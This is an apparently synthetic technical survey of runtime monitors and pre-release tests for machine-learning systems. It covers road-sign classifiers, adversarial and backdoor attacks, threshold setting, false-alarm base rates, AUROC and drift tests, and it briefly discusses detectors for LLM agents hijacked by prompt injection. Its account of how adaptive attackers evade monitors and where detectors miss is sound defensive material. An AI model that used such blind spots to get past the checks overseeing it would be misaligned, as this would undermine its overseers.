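# Runtime monitors and pre-deployment tests as defences for deployed machine-learning systems

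## What can go wrong in a deployed model, and where monitors and tests look

A runtime monitor observes a machine-learning model in use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, without changing the model. A model testing tool looks for a model's failures before release, or proves, within stated limits, that it has none. Developers apply both to image classifiers, malware filters, language models and the agents built on them.

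Machine-learning models need monitors and tests because they learn their tasks from examples. Nobody writes down the rule a model follows, so engineers have no specification to check it against. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of systems such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, add that people cannot easily trace how a model reaches an answer, that the range of possible inputs is too large to validate in full, and that neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. The simplest monitor, which would read only the model's own confidence, would miss those confident errors.

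### A road sign on its way through the network

Take a classifier in a car that reads road signs. A camera forms an image and stores it as numbers, and some software may remove noise from it. The numbers then enter a neural network, a chain of layers in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and passes the result through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The value that a unit takes on a given image is its activation. The network learned the weights in those sums during training, and they stay fixed afterwards. The last layer yields one raw score $x_i$ for each class of sign, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

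$$\sigma(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the highest confidence score. Other software in the car acts on this output, for instance by showing the speed limit on the dashboard or braking.

A system that reads speed-limit signs can fail even when every part is working. The camera might deliver a clear daylight picture of a 30 sign, like thousands in the training data, and the network might still read it as 80. This is an ordinary error, a wrong answer on an input from the same distribution as the training data. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) attribute such errors mainly to overfitting, where a network has learned the noise in its examples, and to training data with too little variety. These errors are common. Ferreira and colleagues put the accuracy of the best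 classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at close to 91 per cent, so it gets about one test image in eleven wrong.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The road-sign reader in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) encountered both known signs in non-standard physical forms and signs with no counterpart among its 41 training classes. The only right response to the second kind is to refuse to classify it, and the system labelled one unfamiliar directional board "unknown" with 91 per cent confidence. Networks without an "unknown" option can do much worse. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a classifier on handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified around 4,000 of them as digits with a probability between 0.95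 and 1.

Researchers name these varieties inconsistently. Ferreira and colleagues use "novelty" for an object that belongs to no known class, "covariate shift" for fog or a failing sensor degrading a picture with familiar content, and "semantic shift" for a known object with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained in summer. In *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations*, Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes, which Ferreira and colleagues call novelty. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, defines out-of-distribution data as any data collected at a different time than the training data, and possibly under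 different conditions, which, read literally, includes nearly everything a deployed model receives.

The line between out-of-distribution inputs and ordinary errors is also blurry. A sign half hidden by a branch is in-distribution if the training set held many such pictures and out-of-distribution if it held none, with no obvious cutoff in between. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are not, a monitor should be judged by the wrong answers it catches.

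Drift is a lasting change after release, either in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. One foggy image is an out-of-distribution input, while a lens that clouds over during a winter causes drift, and a single image from each might look the same. The mix of classes can also change while every object keeps its appearance. Sayyed and colleagues call this prior shift and give the example of a detector that encounters more animals in the countryside than in town. The most troublesome kind of drift changes the correct outputs but not the images. If a government changes the meaning of a road sign, the same image needs a new output, and a monitor that only compares images with the training data will not detect the change. None of the four shifts that Sayyed and colleagues define covers this case.

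An adversarial input is one that somebody altered on purpose to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. Vassilev and colleagues call such an input an adversarial example and the attack evasion. Their cases include black and white stickers that researchers put on road signs to mislead a classifier. Graffiti on a sign may cause the same misreading, but it counts as an out-of-distribution input because nobody searched for the pattern that fools the network. A single picture may not reveal the difference, but it matters to the defender because an attacker, unlike graffiti, can adapt when the defender adds a monitor.

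Some real attackers make adversarial examples without using optimisation. In one case in the NIST taxonomy, a commercial detector of phishing pages marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

Corrupted weights damage the network itself, whereas the failures above come in through the camera or need no fault at all. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) consider bit flips in the memory that stores the weights. A hardware fault or deliberate disturbance of the memory chip can cause these flips. A flip in the exponent of a floating-point weight may turn a normal number into an enormous one, and the classifier still returns well-formed, often confident answers.

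People easily confuse this with a backdoor, which is also in the weights but got there during training. The attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small patch, and labels them with a class of the attacker's choice. The network learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. A sticker on a stop sign can be either a backdoor trigger, which relies on an association the attacker planted, or an adversarial patch, which exploits a weakness the network has anyway. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly classify backdoor poisoning as an attack on training, along with model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly.

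If the supplier also sells the classifier as an online service, a stranger can send it pictures, record the answers and use them to reconstruct the model. The NIST taxonomy calls this model extraction. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, an attacker cannot copy the model exactly and so aims for a different model that does the task about as well. Extraction can succeed even if every answer is correct. It is easy to mistake for black-box evasion, in which an attacker also sends a stream of queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent methods, to find one picture that the classifier gets wrong. Extraction often prepares for evasion, because the attacker can test pictures privately on the extracted model.

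### What an attacker may change and may know

Claims about defences against adversarial inputs mean little without a statement of what the attacker can do. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$: the largest change to an input that the attacker is assumed to make, measured in a stated metric. With $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct class, $f$ for the classifier and $\delta$ for the change, the attacker looks for

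$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \epsilon .$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to output one particular wrong class. The subscript $p$ names the metric used to measure the change to the input. With $p=2$, the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change; with $p=\infty$, it limits the change to any single pixel value. Sateesan and Dushku, for example, use a budget of 8/255 in the second metric, so no colour value moves by more than 8 of the 255 steps on its scale. The budget is an assumption made for the sake of measurement, and a sticker violates this assumption because it changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount.

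Next comes access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it: architecture, weights and training data. That permits calculus. The fast gradient sign method, which Sayyed and colleagues give as the basic example, computes how the network's training error $\mathcal{L}$ changes with each pixel and then moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

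where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model and works from its answers, or builds an attack on a substitute model and hopes that it carries over. It often does. Gray-box attacks lie between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

Attackers also differ in whether they know about the monitor. An oblivious attacker designs an input against the model alone, whereas an adaptive attacker knows about the monitor too and designs the input to get past both. This distinction is easy to confuse with how much the attacker knows about the model, because Vassilev and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as part of the white-box setting. But the attacker in TERMon knows the classifier's architecture and every weight and nothing about the monitor, so the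 attack is both white-box and oblivious. A paper that reports success against "white-box attacks" may therefore have tested its monitor only against attackers who did not know about it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that seemed effective against weak attackers and failed against stronger ones, and they ask for adaptive attacks in every evaluation.

### Monitors, tests and changes to the model

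Before release, an engineer has the correct answers and can run the road-sign classifier on labelled pictures, attack it, or try to prove that no change within a set limit alters its output on a given picture. At run time there are no labels. Cheng and colleagues make this the central difficulty of monitoring, because without a label showing whether the sign is really there, a monitor has to infer errors indirectly. It can compare the camera with another sensor, apply knowledge about the world, check that the answers stay consistent from frame to frame, or track how the network arrives at its decision.

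Tests before release can uncover ordinary errors and weaknesses to known attacks, but they cannot detect faults that develop later, such as a lens clouding over or a bit flipping a year after release.

A third group of defences changes the model. The best known is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack the network with altered pictures during training and teach it the correct labels for them. The network then resists such attacks better but usually loses some accuracy on clean pictures. MohajerAnsari and Salarpour (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, call it the most widely adopted defence for road-sign recognition. A monitor avoids that loss of accuracy, and Schotschneider and colleagues point out that it also avoids the need to retrain a certified system and have it approved again.

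A monitor cannot supply a better answer by itself, so after an alarm the car needs a fallback, and the right one depends on the failure. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor helps when a camera breaks but not when an object of a known class looks unfamiliar. For an object outside every known class, the fallback should not rely on getting a correct label.

### Four places to look

A monitor can observe a model's inputs, activations, outputs, or query history. The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues covers the first three. It includes only monitors that run outside the network and do not modify it, and its overview lists 16 methods published between 2019 and 2024.

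Input monitors examine the image. One trains a second network to reconstruct familiar images and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliar data. Another, by Liu and colleagues, computes how much the image can change before the network's answer changes, because adversarial inputs tend to need only a small change. That quantity depends on the network as well as the image, so the survey's categories overlap slightly. Monitors of internal representations record the range of each unit's activations during training and flag an image that produces activations outside that range. Output monitors examine the confidence scores, for instance how evenly they are spread over the classes or how much they change when software slightly transforms the image.

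Schotschneider and colleagues then mark which failures each kind addresses, with one to three ticks:

| What the monitor observes | Ordinary errors | Out-of-distribution inputs | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal representations | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Outputs | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The survey does not define the ticks. Three may mean more published methods or better ones, and the 16 methods come from different tasks and datasets, so the table is not a reliable ranking. The written assessment is more useful. Input monitors cope with obvious anomalies but struggle with subtle ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Monitors of activations give more insight into the cause of an error but often need a lot of computation. Output monitors are simple but less reliable when the network is confidently wrong. The survey concludes that no single monitor covers all the risks.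 One of its examples is a road-sign system in which Hacker and colleagues combine separate monitors for adversarial changes, confidence scores and the image regions that drove the decision, and train a further model to weigh the monitors' outputs.

The table has no column for corrupted weights, although one of the 16 methods looks for silent data corruption. Model extraction is missing altogether, understandably, because the evidence for it lies in the fourth place, the history of queries. Each picture a thief submits may look harmless, and only the sequence reveals the theft. The query history is also the only place where an attacker can leave no trace, by preparing the attack on a substitute model without ever querying the target.

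Language-model developers watch much the same places, often with guard models, separate classifiers that read a model's inputs or outputs and can block them.

### One chance or many

How good a monitor has to be depends on how long a failure lasts. Sateesan and Dushku call an anomaly persistent if it changes the stored model, or the process that produces the inputs, and stays active over many inferences (an inference is one run of the network on one input). Flipped weights and a degrading sensor are persistent. A transient anomaly, such as a strange picture or an adversarial example, affects a single inference and leaves nothing behind, so the monitor has to catch it during that inference.

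Their own monitor shows what the difference is worth. It checks eight numbers per inference, two from the input, three from the activations and three from the output, and flags the inference if any of them leaves its normal range. For persistent anomalies, it raises an alarm when at least two of the last three inferences carry a flag. If each inference has an independent probability $p$ of a flag, the probability of an alarm in a given window of three is

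$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 .$$

In the experiment, the monitor flagged 1.03 per cent of a healthy model's inferences, which gives an alarm in roughly one window in 3,000. The classifier had been trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and when it was shown pictures of house numbers, the monitor flagged only 13.6 per cent of them. The monitor is therefore poor at detecting single foreign pictures, since it misses about six in seven. But under the formula, a flag rate of 13.6 per cent gives an alarm in about one window in twenty, so a lasting stream of foreign pictures would soon trigger one.

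The calculation somewhat overstates the monitor's performance. Consecutive camera frames resemble each other, so one odd but harmless sign could trigger three flags in a row. Sateesan and Dushku assume that the flags are independent, but they acknowledge that a deployment would need a check on clean inputs in their natural order.

A sticker on a stop sign fits neither category well, because it leaves the car's camera and network untouched but stays in view during the whole approach. In the road test of *AdROD* (2026), a camera approached a stop sign with a printed adversarial patch from 20 metres away, and the patch had no effect until frame 126, when the camera was close enough. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that a car breaks a traffic rule only if it misses the sign over many frames. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that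 commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides the sign must succeed at every moment when a detection could enter that memory. The same memory presumably makes it easier to get the car to detect a sign that is not there, since one false detection might then persist.

Giving a monitor more chances to catch a fault also takes time. In the weakest of the harmful weight corruptions that Sateesan and Dushku tried, the monitor flagged 66.5 per cent of inferences, and they calculated that the two-of-three rule catches the corruption within twelve inferences with a probability of at least 99 per cent. At ten frames a second, the rate in an example by Cheng and colleagues, twelve inferences take 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 17 metres.

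## How a score becomes an alarm

A detector is a monitor that judges individual inputs. It computes a score from the input, compares the score with a threshold and triggers a response if the score is higher. Detectors differ mostly in how they compute the score, which might be a reconstruction error or an activation's distance from its usual range. The comparison and response steps are much the same across detectors, and they largely determine whether a detector is useful in operation.

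Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

### Setting the threshold

Nobody knows in advance what the next attack or unfamiliar object will look like, so engineers often set the threshold from clean data alone. They choose a false-positive rate $\alpha$, run the detector on $n$ clean inputs that it did not see in training, and take a quantile of the scores $s$:

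$$\theta = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(s(x_1), \ldots, s(x_n)\big).$$

Setting the threshold on 10,000 clean images for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent leaves 100 scores above it. A target of 0.1 per cent leaves only ten, so the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower than the target by chance.

The false-positive target also holds only while clean inputs resemble the sample. Suppose the clean scores follow a normal curve and a new camera shifts them all upwards by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for 1 per cent false positives then gives 3.4 per cent, even with no attacker and no fault in the detector. A shift of one full standard deviation gives 9.2 per cent.

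Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured shifts of this kind in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Their detectors search the records of agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client, for signs that text planted in a tool's output has hijacked the agent. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80 per cent of the hijacked sessions in the training data, then tested it on a field of work whose tools it had never encountered. The false-positive rate of a simple logistic regression rose from 12–32 per cent, depending on the field, to 50–72 per cent. A much better detector, built on a pretrained text encoder, saw its false-positive rate rise from 0.1 to 10.6 per cent on web tasks, and it missed about two thirds of the hijacks on banking tasks. Resetting the thresholds with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new field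 only partly helped.

A detector can also raise fewer false alarms in deployment than in testing. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages whose threshold gave 10 per cent false positives on a test set. In a 37-day trial at a company that suffered no attack, its accuracy was 97.12 per cent, so only 2.9 per cent of the harmless packages raised an alarm.

A detector with the correct false-positive rate can still miss many of the inputs it is meant to flag. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, whereas a deployed system has to use one threshold for all of them. They tested ODIN, a detector based on the classifier's confidence, at a single threshold with 5 per cent false positives.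 It missed 4 per cent of the images in one unfamiliar collection and 51 per cent in another, a collection of house numbers.

### Rare attacks, frequent alarms

Consider a service that receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent catches 90 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore 0.9 per cent. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is harmful, and $D$ and $F$ are the detection and false-positive rates,

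$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision to only 1 per cent. At the old detection rate, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-positive rate fell to about one in 11,000.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer security. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of around one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2 per cent of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson believed that the security officer would by then have stopped reacting. He gave no measurements to support this, but he did mention old advice to defeat burglar alarms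 in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Good test results can hide how many alarms will be false in deployment, because test sets contain far too many attacks. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples in the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited. When they recalculated the logistic regression's results for a 2 per cent attack rate, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were used. It was 11.7 per cent against ordinary sessions and 3.9 per cent against "hard negatives", the ones easiest to mistake for attacks.

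The number of false alarms depends on how many decisions a detector makes as well as on its false-positive rate. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) reports 99.57 per cent accuracy and a 0.61 per cent false-positive rate for a detector of network-flooding attacks. At the 340 flows a second measured on the paper's testbed, that would mean about two false alarms a second. The company in *One Detector Fits All* could tolerate a threshold set for 10 per cent false positives. Its figures imply only about 43 packages a day, and the threshold produced 1.24 false alarms a day. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the same paper sets the threshold for 0.1 per cent false positives.

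A defender can also check fewer inputs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. In its worked example, a detector with the same rates as the one above has a precision of 8.3 per cent when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and 47.6 per cent when one in 100 is. However, attacks on everything else go unchecked.

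### What AUROC hides

Most papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. But it averages over all false-positive rates, most of which would be too high for a deployed system.

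Suppose that the harmless and the harmful scores both follow normal curves with the same spread, and that their means lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad D = \Phi(d - z_F),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_F$ is the threshold that gives the false-positive rate $F$, measured in standard deviations above the harmless mean. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to $d = 2.33$. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent requires a threshold of 2.33 too, exactly at the mean of the harmful scores, so the detector catches half of the harmful inputs. On the service with 100 attacks among a million inputs, its results would be:

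| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 85 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 22 | 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 8 | 100 | 7.6% |

A quite different detector can have the same AUROC. One might score 90 per cent of attacks above every harmless input and the remaining tenth just like harmless inputs. Its AUROC is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, yet it catches 90 per cent of attacks with practically no false alarms. Somebody choosing between the two detectors needs to know the detection rate at the false-positive rate they can tolerate, which AUROC does not provide.

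Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that even a perfect AUROC guarantees only that some threshold separates the two groups. If the gap is narrow, a slightly misplaced threshold can cause many errors. They propose a measure that averages both error rates over all thresholds and so improves as the gap widens. They acknowledge that its dependence on the scale of the scores is a weakness. Stretching the scale and moving the threshold with it changes the measure, even though the same inputs raise alarms.

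### Combining monitors

When two monitors make independent errors and either of them can raise the alarm, the combined rates are

$$D = 1-(1-D_1)(1-D_2), \qquad F = 1-(1-F_1)(1-F_2).$$

If either one can raise the alarm, two detectors from the second row of the table would catch 75 per cent of attacks, with 2 per cent false positives. If both must agree, they would catch 25 per cent, with 0.01 per cent false positives.

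A fair comparison between one detector and two keeps the overall false-positive rate fixed, here at 1 per cent. At that rate, a single detector catches 50 per cent of attacks. In a pair, each detector must run at a false-positive rate of about 0.5 per cent, where it catches 40 per cent of attacks, and together they catch 64 per cent. That gain depends on the two catching different attacks. If they catch the same ones but raise false alarms on different harmless inputs, the pair catches only 40 per cent, which is worse than the single detector. Detectors are likely to catch the same attacks when both scores come from the same network, since an input that looks normal in one layer often looks normal in the next.

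Learned combinations can also perform worse than a single detector. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images and found that the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times that of one of its members. If 1 per cent of images were AI-generated, 57 per cent of that member's alarms would be correct, compared with 13 per cent of the ensemble's.

### After the alarm

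Rejecting the input is the quickest response, and it works where a refusal does little harm, as when a user can send another picture. A car needs a fallback, and Ferreira and colleagues describe a common one, switching to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect network. But for tasks like finding pedestrians in camera images, engineers rarely have a simpler system that works, so designs tend to rely on emergency braking or the human driver. A driver needs time to take over, which is dangerous when the hazard is close, and a sudden stop on a motorway is also dangerous.

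The base-rate problem makes human review of flagged inputs difficult. At one minute each, the 10,000 alarms in the example above would take about 167 hours a day to review, which would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Each flagged input must also either wait for a verdict or pass before anyone has reviewed it.

Logging alone doesn't interrupt service or prevent failures, but it lets engineers measure the false-positive rate on real traffic before alarms have consequences. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) recommend continuing to keep logs after release, to find failures that the monitors missed and to recalibrate the monitors at set intervals. Someone should check the logs for attacks before each recalibration, because treating attacks as clean data would raise the threshold.

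The monitor itself can crash, respond too late or lose a sensor, so its designers have to choose what the system does when that happens. It can fail open and let inputs through unchecked, or fail closed and treat every input as suspect, which stops the service. A monitor that silently stops raising alarms is harder to deal with, because a working monitor also raises none when inputs are normal. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues advise testing monitors on artificially altered data before release. Operators could repeat the test in service by occasionally submitting an input that should trigger an alarm.

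### Monitors inside a whole system

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for a monitor in its setting: the hazard it removes (safety gain), the hazard that remains (residual hazard) and the loss of service it causes (availability cost). In one experiment, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars. Its monitor checked the contrast of each image and the consistency of detections between frames, and any alarm stopped the car. The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors but prevented only half of the accidents, and it reduced availability by 80 per cent.

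The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the journey. With a 1 per cent false-positive rate per frame and independent frames, the car would have an 11 per cent chance of completing the 220 frames of a test run without a needless stop. The simulation somewhat exaggerated the effect of false alarms, because a car that stopped never started again.

False alarms can reduce safety too. In the same paper, a drone in an emergency chose a landing zone from camera images, and a monitor could reject the zones it considered. If the monitor rejected them all, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was, possibly above a road. In some images the monitor rejected good zones, which left the drone less safe than it would have been without the monitor.

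Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these measures to vision-based landing, where software works out an aircraft's position from the runway in a camera image. They trained a small network to find the runway and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. It missed or misplaced the runway in about one image in five. Three monitors ran in sequence. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach. Another checked four image properties, such as brightness, against extreme quantiles of the training data, and the last checked whether values in the network's final layer stayed within the ranges typical of correct detections. The last column below follows from the other three, which are percentages of all images:

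| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Flight position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Network values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, and the results support this. Together they catch 48 per cent of the errors, close to the 51 per cent that independent monitors would catch. But their false alarms barely overlap either, so the system needlessly rejects 31 per cent of all images. Of the answers that get through, 17.7 per cent are wrong, only slightly fewer than the 20.2 per cent with no monitor. The position and image monitors reject right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. However, the test set included images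 from outside the normal approach, where the designers want a rejection even if the network is right.

The image monitor rejected 19 per cent of these uncorrupted pictures, far more than one would expect from thresholds set at extreme quantiles, such as the paper's example of 1 per cent. When Dario and colleagues added a medium defocus blur, it rejected every picture, including the 58 per cent that the network still got right. They consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare. With a medium frosted-glass blur, however, the monitor caught only about a sixth of the network's errors. They conclude that the availability of all three monitors remains too low for use in safety-critical systems.

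## Inputs unlike the training data

A stream of inputs gives a monitor more evidence than a single input. One dark picture may be chance, but if most of a thousand pictures are darker than is typical of the training set, something has changed. Drift monitors therefore compare batches of inputs with the training data, while out-of-distribution detectors score inputs one at a time. Most of these methods work without correct answers, so they measure how unusual the inputs are rather than how many outputs are wrong.

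### Three kinds of drift

Under covariate shift, the distribution $p(x)$ of inputs $x$ changes, but the distribution $p(y|x)$ of correct outputs $y$ for a given input stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

Label shift, which Sayyed and colleagues call prior shift, changes how often each class occurs, $p(y)$, but not what each class looks like, $p(x|y)$. Real drift changes $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label for a given input, as when a road sign gets a new meaning.

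A monitor that uses only inputs can detect label shift, because new class frequencies also change the mix of images. Real drift may leave $p(x)$ unchanged, and detecting it then requires true labels. According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), most drift detectors use such labels to track the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it worsens significantly. Suppose a classifier's normal error rate is 5 per cent. Measured over 400 labelled inputs, that rate has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points from chance alone, so an alarm limit three standard deviations above normal would be 8.3 per cent.

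Labels often come late. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Developers then monitor the inputs or the predictions instead, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* points out that this assumes a change in either means worse performance.

*What Changed?* (2026) proposes a monitor that separately measures changes in the inputs and changes in the input-output relation. In the paper's own tests, the monitor identified the type of every drift and raised no false alarms, but it needed 500 to 1,650 samples to react. The paper also shows that constant rechecking can mislead. When a drift was close to the alarm threshold, a monitor that kept recomputing ordinary confidence intervals reached a decision in 63 per cent of runs, and those decisions were split almost evenly between the two possible responses. A stricter method withheld a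 decision in these cases but took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long on clear ones.

### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test computes how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one number per input, such as an image's brightness. For every value $z$, it takes the share of inputs at or below $z$ in each sample, $F_p(z)$ and $F_q(z)$, and its statistic is the largest gap between them:

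$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|.$$

If 60 per cent of the training images but only 45 per cent of today's images fall below some brightness, and the gap is no larger at any other brightness, $Z$ is 0.15. With 200 images in each sample, the limit for an alarm at the 5 per cent level is about 0.136, so this gap triggers an alarm. With 100 in each, the limit is 0.192, so the same gap is attributed to chance and triggers no alarm.

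Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors of numbers. It uses a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is close to 1 for two very similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,\tilde{x}) + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x',\tilde{x}') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,x').$$

Here $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ come from the training data, and $x'$ and $\tilde{x}'$ come from the current data. If the distributions are the same, inputs are as similar across the two samples as within them, and the result is zero. To check whether a positive value could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles all the inputs into two random groups and counts how often the groups give a value at least as large.

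The population stability index (PSI), a measure common in credit scoring, divides the range of a feature into bins. With $e_i$ for the share of the reference data in bin $i$ and $a_i$ for the share of the current data,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

Here is a calculation with three bins:

| Bin | Reference | Current | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | −0.2 × ln 0.6 = 0.102 |
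| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139 |
| Total | | | 0.241 |

The usual industry threshold is 0.2, so this change would trigger an alarm. If half as many inputs had moved, the current shares would be 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and the index would be 0.063.

Statistical tests for shifts in the inputs don't work well on raw pixels because photographs contain too many numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. They altered collections of handwritten digits and small photographs with noise, rotations, missing classes and the fast gradient sign attack. Their best method ran every image through the classifier and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of the ten confidence scores. Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level would give a 40 per cent chance of at least one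 false alarm, so they tested each score at 0.5 per cent (the Bonferroni correction). The method detected 47 per cent of the shifts from 100 images, 70 per cent from 1,000 and 79 per cent from 10,000. With 1,000 images, it detected 54 per cent of the shifts that affected only a tenth of the images.

Some of the differences that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. In one collection, the training pictures showed objects from one side and the new pictures showed them from the other. The tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also raised an alarm on the standard split of the handwritten digits into training and test data, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes more generally that monitors that compare distributions need no labels, but the shifts they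 detect may not affect performance.

A later comparison, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026), focused on false alarms. It simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features, partly with the open-source libraries Alibi Detect and Evidently. When the data had not changed, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. Sampling noise is the likely cause. If there is no drift and the reference sample is much larger than the batch, the expected PSI is roughly $(B-1)/n$ for $B$ bins and a batch of $n$ records. With ten bins, that is 0.18 for a batch of 50, just below the threshold, and 0.045 for a batch of 200.

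In the same experiment, Singh shifted the age feature by 5 to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the drift on up to 90 per cent of days, whereas MMD almost never did. Rabanser and colleagues had found that separate tests and MMD performed about equally well. The results probably differ because Singh altered only one feature, and changing one feature has little effect on a kernel that measures similarity across all 14.

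Singh's other conclusions are less well supported. The paper reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but its detailed results list the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction. The counts are also oddly low. A daily test at the 5 per cent level should raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even on one feature, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged 0.4 at most.

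### Estimating accuracy without labels

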